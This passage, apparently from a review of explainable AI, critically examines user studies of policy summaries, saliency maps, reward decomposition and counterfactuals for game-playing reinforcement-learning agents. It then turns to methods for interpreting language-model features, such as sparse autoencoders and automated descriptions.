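Huber and colleagues' version for their own Pacman agents subtracted the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. The two versions can rank states differently, as in this example with invented Q-values.

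| State | Up | Down | Left | Right | Best − worst | Best − second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ghost nearby | 97 | 97 | 100 | 98 | 3 | 2 |
| 2. Ghost on the left only | 90 | 80 | 10 | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| 3. Ghosts everywhere except on the right | 15 | 12 | 10 | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| 4. One step after state 3 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 78 | 68 | 64 |

The original formula ranks state 2 first because one move there is fatal, while the newer one ranks state 3 first because only one move there is safe. Huber and colleagues changed the formula because their version of the game has nine joystick actions, some of which do the same thing. Two of their three agents hardly used certain actions, so the lowest Q-value could be arbitrary. But if two equivalent actions are the only escapes, the gap between their Q-values is close to zero, and the new formula makes the state look unimportant.

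With room for two clips, the newer formula would choose states 3 and 4, which are nearly identical. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV prevents this. In the 2021 version, the program considers states from most to least important and skips any that is too similar to one already chosen, so it would choose states 3 and 2.

Importance also depends on the agent's estimates. If an agent has never learned that ghosts are dangerous, its Q-values near a ghost will be similar, and the summary may leave out the moments when the agent dies. A user who suspects such a gap needs a way to ask for other clips. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents a system that answers users' queries with demonstrations of the agent's behaviour.

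In the original tests, a total of 88 people tried to pick the better of two Pacman agents from short summaries. They chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips or clips from the start of the game.

### Important moments against heat maps

Huber and colleagues then tested whether heat maps add anything to the clips. In Pacman, the player eats pills in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a "power pill" briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them for a lot of points. The researchers trained one agent on the ordinary score, one with rewards only for eating power pills, and one with a large extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

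The 133 participants saw five clips of each agent, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random. Half of each group also saw LRP heat maps laid over the video. Participants picked up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones. They also saw the agents in pairs and chose which of the two they would want to play for them.

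| Clips | Object score | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random, with heat maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with heat maps | 2.55 | 71% |

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly raised the object score both with and without heat maps. It also helped people choose the better agent, but this improvement was significant only without the maps. The heat maps did not significantly improve either measure, although the researchers had expected them to matter more in the object task than the choice of clips. With random clips, people who saw the maps got half the object score of those who did not.

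The saliency maps may have helped people describe the agents in their own words. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, these descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.088). More people with maps noticed that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pacman.

Several things could explain why the maps had so little effect. They changed constantly as the video played, and fewer than a third of participants' justifications mentioned them. In pilot studies, some people took widely spread highlighting as a sign of a thoughtful agent, when it meant that the agent had not learned what was important. A check with randomised network weights also showed that the maps barely depended on the action they were supposed to explain. A viewer can't learn from such a map why the agent turned left instead of right, so the result is weak evidence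 about better saliency methods.

### Expected reward by type

An alternative is to show what kinds of reward the agent expects. In reward decomposition, designers train a separate Q-value for each type of reward and add them up to choose an action:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*_c(*s*, *a*)

where *c* runs over the types. For example, a Q-value of 60 for moving left might consist of 45 for normal pills, 20 for power pills, 5 for blue ghosts and −10 for the risk of dying. A bar chart of these parts resembles feature saliency, except that it divides the output among rewards and not among parts of the input.

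Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested reward-decomposition bars on 159 people with Pacman agents and 127 with agents that drive on a motorway. The driving agents received different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS moments or random ones, with or without bars. For each pair of rewards, they judged whether the agent prioritised one, and which, or was indifferent between them.

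In both environments, people who saw bars for random moments did significantly better than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips without bars. HIGHLIGHTS improved on random clips only in Pacman. Showing bars for HIGHLIGHTS moments was no better overall than showing them for random ones. The bars helped more even though the people who saw them got still images, while everyone else watched video.

However, the test strongly favoured the bars. Participants had to judge which reward the agent valued more, and the bars show this almost directly. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. For Pacman, they had also established the correct answers partly by looking at the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. The study therefore shows that people can read the bars, but not that they could predict the agent's moves in a new maze.

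The bars can explain an agent only if its designers separated the rewards before training. A tall bar also doesn't necessarily mean that a single item is worth much to the agent. The maze has so many normal pills that an agent with the standard rewards concentrated on them, although each is worth less than anything else it can eat.

### Counterfactual game states

A counterfactual for an agent is a slightly changed state in which it would act differently. Suppose Pacman takes a long route to a pill but would take the direct one if a nearby ghost were removed. The ghost then explains the detour. Saulières (2025) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and notes that counterfactual explanations are under-represented in research on agents.

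Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, used such explanations to expose a faulty agent. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, a game in which the player's ship shoots at descending aliens. One agent was normal and the other could not see its own ship. The researchers told 60 people that one of the two had a faulty sensor, showed them a video of each, and asked which agent was faulty and what it couldn't see.

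Participants then went through 20 frames from the games. Each frame appeared beside a second one in which the agent would supposedly act differently, with the differences highlighted. Half of the participants saw second frames generated by a neural network, and the other half saw the closest match from 25 million real frames.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faulty agent, generated frames | 57% | 90% |
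| Found the faulty agent, real frames | 63% | 47% |
| Named the fault, generated frames | 0% | 60% |
| Named the fault, real frames | 0% | 17% |

The fall from 63% to 47% was not significant, but the real frames helped much less. Even with 25 million real frames to choose from, the best match could have extra aliens or come from a different stage of the game. The ship also moved in some of the real frames, which hid the fault. In the generated frames for the faulty agent, the ship never moved, while other objects did. Participants also saw a chart of how often they had marked each object as relevant, and some said it influenced them most.

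Most of the generated frames were probably not true counterfactuals. When Huber and colleagues later tested Olson's method on the same two agents for *GANterfactual-RL*, only 17% to 18% of the frames it generated made the agent take the intended action. People can still use such frames to find an object that the agent can't see, since they only have to notice that the object never changes, but the frames are unreliable for learning when the agent would, for example, turn left.

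*GANterfactual-RL* therefore introduced a new way to generate the frames. It sorts recorded states by the action that the agent took in them, then trains a network to translate a picture from one group to another, much as similar networks turn photographs of horses into zebras. Training rewards the network for three things:

- the new picture looks like a real frame,
- a second network, which has learned to imitate the agent's choices, assigns it the intended action,
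- translating it back gives the original picture.

The second network only imitates the agent, so the real agent may still act differently. For three Pacman agents, the new frames produced the intended action 46% to 59% of the time, compared with 20% to 28% for Olson's method.

In the user study, all participants saw five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV states for each agent, as still pictures with the action written above. Two groups also had a slider that gradually turned each picture into a counterfactual, made by the old method for one group and the new method for the other. For each of the three agents, participants earned a point if they picked only the object it focused on, though they could also pick Pacman without losing the point. The average score was 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the old ones and 1.65 with the new ones.

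The gain from 0.80 to 1.65 is large and significant (*p* = 0.001), but the way the researchers excluded people may have inflated it. They recruited 30 people per group and removed anyone who never looked at a counterfactual, gave nonsensical answers or finished much too fast. That left 23 people in the group with the new counterfactuals and all 30 in the group without any. Because people could be removed for ignoring counterfactuals only if they were shown some, the group without any may have kept more careless participants.

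Participants also chose which agent should play for them, once to score the most points and once to survive the longest. Counterfactuals made no significant difference. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice requires knowledge of the game as well as the agent. For example, people often assume that surviving longer means scoring more, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts.

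People who saw counterfactuals were not more satisfied either. Those who saw the older counterfactuals were significantly less satisfied than those who saw none (3.20 against 3.77 out of 5), and some participants in both counterfactual groups complained of visual flaws in the pictures.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) had better results with a different kind of counterfactual. When an agent doesn't do what the user expected, the method generates an earlier state that would have led to the expected action. In a user study, these counterfactuals significantly improved people's ability to find what in the environment had caused the agent to fail, and raised their satisfaction and trust. They suit this task because they show the change in the environment directly. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers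 have so far applied counterfactuals for agents only in simple settings, such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Why the three Pacman scores are hard to compare

*GANterfactual-RL* compares its result with those of the two earlier Pacman studies, reporting that participants scored 37% of the maximum with saliency maps, 50% with counterfactuals and 60% with reward bars. The 50% seems to be a mistake, because a score of 1.65 out of 3 is 55%.

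The percentages also measure different things.

| Explanation | What earned points | Reported share of maximum | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps (2021) | Picking up to three objects, with deductions for wrong ones | 37% | can be below zero |
| Counterfactuals (2023) | Picking the one right object, with or without Pacman | 50% (really 55%) | about 10% |
| Reward bars (2022) | Saying which of two rewards comes first, or neither | 60% | about 33% |

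The 10% figure is based on people picking one or two of the six objects at random, which gives 21 possible answers, of which two are right. Someone who understood nothing would therefore do much better on the test for reward bars than on the test for counterfactuals.

Comparing conditions within each study is more informative. In the 2021 study, people who saw only HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips scored 2.50, and adding heat maps raised this to 2.55. If 2.55 is 37% of the maximum, the maps added less than one percentage point. In the 2023 study, people who saw only HIGHLIGHTS-DIV states scored 27%, and adding the new counterfactuals raised this by 28 percentage points. This suggests that counterfactuals help people work out an agent's goal more than heat maps do.

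This comparison is still only suggestive. The groups without added explanations scored about 36% and 27%, although HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose the moments shown to both, so the tests were not equally hard. One group watched video and the other saw still pictures. The agents also differed. The 2021 and 2023 studies penalised being caught by a ghost in different ways, and the 2022 study included an agent that mainly ate normal pills. Nobody has shown people all three explanations for the same agents and scored the answers in the same way.

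### Showing where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS makes a separate summary for each agent, which can hide how two agents differ. Two good players may both consider the same narrow escapes important and make the same moves in them. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) instead look for states in which two policies choose different actions:

π₁(*s*) ≠ π₂(*s*)

Their program, DISAGREEMENTS, lets one agent play and checks at every step what the other would do. When their choices differ, the second agent continues on its own for a few steps, and then the program goes back to the point of disagreement. It later repeats the process with the roles reversed.

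The method chooses which disagreements to show by comparing the states that the two agents end up in. It scales both agents' Q-values to between 0 and 1, then values each final state by adding the two agents' highest Q-values there. The importance of a disagreement is the difference between the two totals. Suppose the two cars' highest Q-values are 0.9 and 0.8 in the first car's final state, and 0.3 and 0.4 in the second car's. The totals are 1.7 and 0.7, so the importance is 1.0. If the cars overtake a lorry on different sides but end up in the same place, the importance is 0.

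Amitai and Amir tested the summaries on 74 people with three agents that play Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. The best agent scored about 110,000 points on average, and the other two scored 50,000 and 55,000. For all three pairs of agents, people were significantly better at picking the stronger one with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS. Several HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because of one clip in which its frog hopped back and forth between logs.

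In another experiment, 45 people had to say which of two driving agents had more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance. DISAGREEMENTS was significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for only one pair of agents, and much of that advantage came from an unlucky set of HIGHLIGHTS clips. An agent with no preference for the right-hand lane happened to be in that lane in every clip.

The importance measure may be part of the reason. If one agent favours speed and the other safety, each may rate its own result at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3. The two agents' ratings then add up to 1.2 for each result, so the measure gives their disagreement zero importance. It finds cases in which both agents' values favour the same outcome, and these reveal differences in skill better than differences in preference.

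Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, select almost the opposite cases. They attribute a disagreement to preference if both agents strongly favour their own action, value the starting state about equally, and are about equally well off by their own measures a few steps later. Their program then infers from these cases which conditions each agent tends to seek. In their example, a car has to merge into an occupied lane, and a cautious agent pulls in behind the other car while a fast one pulls in ahead.

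Separate summaries can also mislead when agents work as a team, because each agent's most likely sequence of tasks may not be part of what the team most often does together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compares a joint summary with a display that shows these individual sequences side by side. In a 20-person study, participants answered questions about coordination more accurately with the joint summary.

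### Testing what a heat map seems to show

The agents' designers also draw conclusions from saliency maps, often without checking those conclusions. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Only three of those claims had further experimental evidence.

The researchers tested three such claims by changing the game and checking whether the saliency changed as each claim predicted. One claim was that an agent playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, had learned to aim for gaps in the wall, because its heat map was bright around a gap. When the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, the saliency around the gap became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not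 restore the pattern, so the brightness depended on the gap's position as well as its presence.

The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pacman. The displayed score was often bright on the saliency map, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the display, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's earnings by different amounts but hardly affected the saliency of the score. The agent did depend on the display, but the map didn't show which changes would harm the agent's play.

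From the video, the researchers also had the impression that enemies near the player were brighter than distant ones, but their tests did not support this. Over 1,000 frames, the relationship between distance and saliency was weak, and its direction varied from enemy to enemy. Moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Three claims about one agent per game are too few to show how often such conclusions fail. The failures also don't prove that the maps were inaccurate. The Breakout map may have correctly reflected an agent that reacted to gaps only in certain places, in which case the mistake was in the general rule people inferred from it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to form hypotheses about an agent, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game.

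## What happens when two modes are shown together

Designers often combine modes in the hope that one will supply what another leaves out, but some attempts have been disappointing. In the study by Huber and colleagues, adding heat maps to clips of Pacman agents brought almost no benefit, and Hase and Bansal found no clear gain from combining four explanations. Cau and Spano point to health studies in which mixed explanations helped experts, but note that researchers have rarely tested them with lay users.

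A second mode may explain something that the first can't, in which case the two are strictly complementary. It may also just give people more information, as more of the first mode would have. It always gives them more to read, which may leave less attention for each mode.

### When a second mode could fill a gap

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, proposed criteria for pairing explanations. The second explanation should add something new, perhaps at a different level of detail, and repeat little of the first. But the two should share enough for users to connect them. For someone who already has explanation *X*, the new information in explanation *Y* is

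*IG*(*Y*, *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the amount of intelligible information in *Y* and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount that the two share. The symbols come from information theory, but Xuan and colleagues suggest only rough stand-ins for *H*, such as an explanation's length or its number of features. The formula is therefore more a way of organising a judgement than a measurement.

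By these criteria, a counterfactual pairs well with feature scores for the same case. Suppose cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. A patient who sees only the scores may think that lowering cholesterol is enough. A patient who sees only a counterfactual that changes blood pressure and exercise may think that cholesterol hardly matters. With both explanations, the patient can avoid both mistakes.

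Xuan and colleagues left user tests to later work, and the loan model shows how their recommended pair of explanations can fail. B's Shapley values, with A as the baseline, exactly fit the flat 20-point charge, and so does the counterfactual in which B earns 60. That rule is wrong, and a user who sees both explanations may only become more confident in it.

### One rule for choosing examples and heat maps

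The largest experiment on combining modes used Bayesian Teaching, which uses a model of the learner to choose examples. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a neural network that classifies photographs. Participants saw a photograph and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which one the network would choose.

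To explain the network's label *y*\* for a photograph *d*, the method picks a set *E* of four training pictures, two from each category. The probability of picking a particular set is

*P*(*E* | *y*\*, *d*) = *f*(*y*\* | *E*, *d*) / Σ *f*(*y*\* | *E′*, *d*)

where the sum runs over all the sets it could have picked. The function *f* is the probability that a simulated learner who has seen only those four pictures would give *d* the same label as the network:

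*f*(*y*\* | *E*, *d*) = *p*(*d* | *e*\*) / [*p*(*d* | *e*\*) + *p*(*d* | *e*)]

Here *e*\* is the pair from the category the network predicts, *e* is the pair from the other category, and *p* measures how well the photograph fits a pair. If the network predicts "flagpole" and the photograph fits the flagpole pair three times as well as the barn pair, *f* is 0.75.

The same idea produces heat maps if one treats the parts of a picture as the examples. The program covers the picture with 1,000 random masks *m*, each of which leaves some parts visible, and records the probability *g* that the network still gives the label *y*. The map is the weighted average of the masks:

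map = Σ *m*ᵢ *g*(*y* | *d*, *m*ᵢ) / Σ *g*(*y* | *d*, *m*ᵢ)

Suppose there were only two masks. One shows just the barn's weathervane, and the network gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.8. The other shows just the wall, and the probability is 0.2. The weathervane then gets a value of 0.8 and the wall 0.2. This is the same calculation as in an existing saliency method, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanations.

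Yang and colleagues divided 631 people among 15 conditions. The table gives the number of people in each.

| Labels and examples | No map | Map as blurring | Map as colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real category names, no examples | 76 | 65 | 71 |
| Real names, helpful examples | 35 | 33 | 33 |
| Real names, random examples | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| "Category A" and "Category B", helpful examples | 38 | 35 | 35 |
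| "Category A" and "Category B", random examples | 36 | 34 | 35 |

No participants saw unnamed categories without examples, because they could only have guessed. Helpful examples had an *f* above 0.8. For the "random" sets, the researchers spread the *f* values evenly from 0 to 1 instead of drawing an ordinary random sample. Many of these sets therefore pointed towards the wrong answer, which makes the helpful ones look better by comparison.

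### Expecting the model to agree with oneself

Each participant made 150 predictions without feedback. The network had labelled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. The main comparison was between people who saw only the photograph and the category names and people who also saw helpful examples and maps.

| Network's label predicted correctly | No explanation | Examples and maps |
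|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Network was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Network was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Without help, people mostly predicted the label they would have chosen themselves, which Yang and colleagues call *belief projection*. Someone who always did this and recognised every picture would predict all of the network's correct labels and none of its mistakes, scoring 33% overall. The tendency was stronger for familiar categories. When people could easily tell the two categories apart, they were more likely to predict the network's correct labels and less likely to predict its mistakes.

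The explanations made people more inclined to expect a mistake. This helped because two thirds of the network's labels were wrong, and predicting a mistake every time would have scored 67%. If the success rates in the table held for other classifiers, the explanations would lower people's overall accuracy on any classifier that was right more than about 64% of the time.

Still, people detected more mistakes than random suspicion would explain. They caught 44%, whereas doubting more labels at random, with the same 6.4-point drop on correct labels, would have raised detection to only about 38%.

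Read in the usual way, the coefficients imply that the maps raised the odds of a correct prediction by about half when the network was wrong and cut them by about 40% when it was right. Compared with random examples, helpful ones more than doubled the odds when the network was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong.

Familiarity probably explains part of this. Few people can tell a Border terrier from a Norwich terrier, so two pictures of each breed teach them the difference and let them predict a correct label they would otherwise have guessed at. Almost everyone can already tell a barn from a flagpole, so they don't need example pictures. But they can use a saliency map that is bright on the weathervane and dark on the walls, because they know that a weathervane is weak evidence of a barn and might look like a flagpole.

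Yang and colleagues conclude that examples and maps complement each other. They showed that the two help with different photographs, which is weaker than showing that people do better with both than with either alone. Showing people examples, whether helpful or random, made no significant difference compared with showing none, so the maps may account for most of the overall gain. The researchers compared people who had both modes with people who had neither, but reported no test of whether the effect of one depended on the other.

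The experiment is also weak evidence about global understanding. The map on each test photograph showed the evidence for the label people had to predict, and the program had chosen the helpful examples to lead them to that label. People may have become better at reading these clues without learning anything they could use on a photograph without them.

### Similar cases with highlighted features

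A simpler combination is to show a similar training case and highlight the part that matters. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, draw a box around the most salient region of the picture being classified. Their program then searches the 50 most similar training pictures for the region that most resembles it. It considers only regions whose saliency is at least a fifth of the highest in their picture. In one example, a network labelled a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon". The boxes show the lemon on the pie and the flesh of a lemon in a training picture.

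In one study, 163 people saw 24 misclassified pictures, each with a similar case. One group saw boxes on half of the pictures, and the other group saw them on the other half. Participants rated how much they agreed that each picture's label was correct, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Kenny and colleagues report that boxed pictures in one half got higher ratings than boxed pictures in the other (1.93 against 1.77, *p* = 0.03). But this compares different pictures, and people rated that half as more correct with or without boxes. A better comparison uses four pictures in that half whose wrong labels were fairly plausible, such as the pie's. Their average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. The researchers chose these pictures after seeing the ratings, and the difference is significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.036).

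Even if the effect is real, its value is unclear. A box around the lemon shows people that the network ignored the pie, which is useful. But the study measured only how correct the label seemed, and people could also trust the network too much if its mistakes seem more correct.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) found signs of that problem. Its 274 participants identified birds in 12 photographs, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12. One group saw no explanation, one saw SHAP heat maps, one saw two similar training pictures, and one saw similar pictures with heat maps on them.

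| Explanation | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI's right answer after a wrong start | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Heat maps | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar pictures | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

None of the explanations clearly improved how people used the advice, and the groups that saw similar pictures relied more on wrong suggestions. Those who saw both modes gave up correct answers most often. Participants also used the explanations alone to predict the AI's suggestions for four more photographs, and examples appeared to help them do this. Similar pictures may make the AI's suggestions easier to predict but also make its mistakes more convincing.

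Casolin and colleagues tried to give every group the same information. They removed the labels from the similar pictures, and argued that the pictures carried about the same information as the heat maps because SHAP highlighted similar features in all of them. Trying to match the information was sensible, but similar heat maps don't guarantee that people learn the same things from a picture as from a map.

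### Contrasts before and after heat maps

When an interface shows two explanations one after the other, people may interpret the second in light of the first. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate explanations in different orders. Their classifier labelled photographs of celebrities as young or old, male or female, and smiling or not.

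Their contrastive explanation has two parts. One lists features that would change the output if they were added, such as high cheekbones that would make the classifier detect a smile. The other shows a small part of the picture that is enough to keep the output the same. The alternatives were LIME and Grad-CAM, both of which highlight regions of the picture.

In one survey, 100 people who worked in information technology each saw 24 faces. They rated how useful one explanation was, then saw a second and rated how much it added to their understanding. They rated a contrastive explanation shown after LIME or Grad-CAM as adding more than LIME or Grad-CAM shown after a contrastive explanation. In a second survey of 100 people, which separated the two parts of the contrastive explanation, the named features accounted for most of its advantage.

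People may have liked the contrastive explanation better wherever it appeared, which is a simpler reading of this result than an effect of order. They rated contrastive explanations as slightly more useful on their own, and Luss and colleagues note that the ratings of added value followed the same pattern. The contrastive explanation was also the only one that put its message into words, whereas viewers had to work out what the highlighted regions meant. To detect an effect of order, a researcher would have to show the same pair in both orders and then give everyone the same test.

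*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) compares showing explanations one at a time with showing them all at once, which matters for mental load. But it has only ten people per group, and all three of its explanations concern features, so it can't show what happens when examples or contrasts are included.

### Joining examples and contrasts in one display

A designer can use one mode to connect the parts of another instead of placing the two side by side. In the step-by-step adjustments by Zhang and colleagues, each step is a small contrast, and together the steps link a similar house to the one in question.

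A program chooses the steps by minimising a weighted sum of five penalties:

loss = *λ*₁ × error + *λ*₂ × size of the changes + *λ*₃ × repeated changes + *λ*₄ × reversals + *λ*₅ × unevenness

The error is the gap between the trace and the AI's own outputs. The other four penalties favour traces that change few attributes at once, change each attribute only once, avoid going up and then down, and move the price by similar amounts at each step. Giving these four more weight makes the trace easier to read but less faithful to the AI's outputs.

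In an example from the interface, the similar house sold for $600,000. Reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet lowers the price by $76,800. Improving its condition by one grade adds $2,800, and moving it from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from the city centre adds $44,800. The result is about $570,700. A second house gives $662,300, and the average weighted by similarity is $620,200.

A user can see from the trace that something is odd, because $44,800 is a large change in the estimated price for moving a house 80 metres. The error may be in the trace rather than the AI, because the AI's estimates for the two houses differ by $49,800, but the steps in the trace lower the price by only about $29,000.

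Zhang and colleagues tested the traces on 330 people, who estimated true house prices or salaries from one to four similar cases. Each person saw the cases alone or with one of three additions: a linear formula, simple linear adjustments or traces. People with traces made significantly smaller errors than the other groups (*p* < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges for the true value. However, the screen also displayed an estimate calculated from the cases, which was most accurate in the trace group, so people in that group may have done better by copying it. The study did not ask anyone to predict the AI's output without help.

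People's errors fell when they had two cases instead of one, then rose when they had four instead of three (*p* = 0.0014). The calculated estimates kept improving as cases were added, so mental load is a likely reason for the rise. In an earlier study with 25 people, three called the traces overwhelming, and participants typically left the steps collapsed.

A trace can also hide the loan rule. If a trace from C to B raises the debt before it adds the default, its steps are the same as they would be under a flat charge. The tripled weight is visible only if the trace adds the default first, and a trace that changes each attribute once can show only one of the two orders.

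*AIDE*, a 2024 system by Nematov and colleagues, builds contrast into its choice of examples. When an output is wrong, it shows both training cases that support the output and cases that oppose it. In one test, a network labelled a picture of a fish as a dog. The dog pictures that supported this label all had people in them, as did the fish pictures that opposed it. Other fish pictures supported the label by contrast, and these had no people. This suggests that the network took people as a sign of a dog, and the researchers found other pictures of fish with people that it had also misclassified.

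The supporting dogs alone might have suggested the same idea, but the contrast with the fish makes it much more convincing. In a survey of 33 volunteers, 26 agreed that the display helped them understand a wrong output, and everyone said that contrast helped. The survey had no comparison group because, Nematov and colleagues explain, *AIDE* shows more information than other methods, so participants would have guessed which one the researchers favoured. That is a fair concern about ratings, but it would have affected a test of prediction less.

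### Telling complementarity from extra information and mental load

The loan model shows why experiments need a separate control for the amount of information. A user who has seen only B's gradient for debt might wrongly apply it to everyone. Contrasts for D could correct this mistake, but so could D's gradient, because the user only needs to see a second applicant. The correction is therefore not evidence that the two modes complement each other.

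Other cases require a second mode. Gradients alone can't show whether a default carries a fixed penalty as well as tripling the weight on debt, because a fixed penalty doesn't change any slope. A contrast that removes B's default shows that it doesn't, since the score rises by 20 points and the tripled weight on a debt of 10 accounts for all of them.

An experiment could separate the three effects by giving everyone the same inputs and outputs, with different explanations for different groups.

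| Group | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Shows what people learn from the inputs and outputs alone |
| Examples | Shows the effect of examples |
| Heat maps | Shows the effect of heat maps |
| Examples and heat maps | Shows the effect of the combination |
| Twice as many examples | Shows whether more of the same mode works as well |
| Heat maps for twice as many inputs | Does the same for heat maps |
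| Examples and an irrelevant display | Shows the cost of having more to read |

Afterwards, everyone would predict the model's outputs for new inputs with no explanation in view. Suppose accuracy was 55% with no explanation, 60% with examples and 62% with heat maps. If the effects added up, people shown both would score 67%. A score of 72% would suggest that each mode made the other more useful. To show that the modes are complementary, the score would also have to be higher than those of the groups given twice as much of one mode.

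A score of 62% would be harder to interpret, because the modes might have taught people the same thing or the combination might have overloaded them. The irrelevant display helps to show which happened. It should take as long to read as a heat map but contain only information unrelated to the model, such as details of the camera. If people learn less from examples when this display is beside them, the added load impairs learning. Misplaced heat maps, like those Baer and colleagues used to vary faithfulness, would be a poor substitute because they can mislead people as well as burden them.

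Separate groups are also safer than showing each person several versions. *FaCT* (2025) asked people to rate sets of pictures with and without heat maps, but nobody saw both versions of the same set. That works for ratings, but someone who has learned a model's rule from heat maps can't unlearn it before seeing the examples.

The main obstacle to testing whether two modes strengthen each other is the number of people needed. With equal groups, the estimate of this interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of either mode's average effect, so it needs four times as many people for the same precision. Yang and colleagues already have data from the four groups needed for a first estimate: 76 people with neither mode, 35 with helpful examples, 136 with maps and 66 with both.

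## The three modes applied to language models

The loan model takes three named features and returns a score. A language model takes any text and generates more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nobody can list the features of every possible prompt in advance, and two answers can mean the same thing without sharing a word.

Language models also usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanation of its own answer can vary between runs too, and warns against treating one run as definitive.

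Researchers therefore have to turn the behaviour into something they can count. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) choose a yes-or-no question about the model's answers, such as whether an answer misstates a certain number. They run the prompt 30 times and have a second language model answer the question for each run. The share of runs that get a yes then serves the same purpose as the score in the loan model.

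Two things can replace the missing list of features. One is the tokens of the prompt. The other is a set of internal features, which are patterns of activity inside the network. Researchers often find these with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the activity *x* at one layer as a longer list of numbers *h*, nearly all of them zero:

*h* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁),  *x̂* = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂

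ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s so that *x̂* stays close to *x* while few entries of *h* are above 0. Each entry of *h* is an internal feature, and its value is the feature's activation. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines an autoencoder that turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features. The features don't come with names, so someone has to work out what each one responds to, usually from examples.

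### Texts that most activate a feature

The obvious method is to run a large collection of text through the model, sort the text by a feature's activation and read the top of the list. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can go wrong, using single neurons in BERT, an early language model, instead of autoencoder features.

The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with a date, and the sentences from novels described people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher who had only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron the wrong label.

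Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked them. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, and in 14% of random sets. But they also saw one in 82% of the sets that scored highest on a random mixture of neurons, and there is no reason to think such a mixture means anything. A clear pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron is therefore poor evidence that the neuron stands for one concept.

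Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from one source occupy their own region of the network's space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore a few neighbours that resemble each other. Across four collections of text, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. The researchers recommend checking any interpretation on several collections.

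### Automated descriptions and sampling across the range

Reading texts for every feature by hand would take too long, so researchers now have language models write the descriptions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave 40 short texts per feature, with the active tokens marked, to Llama 3.1 70B and asked it what the texts had in common. They estimated the cost at $200 for a million features.

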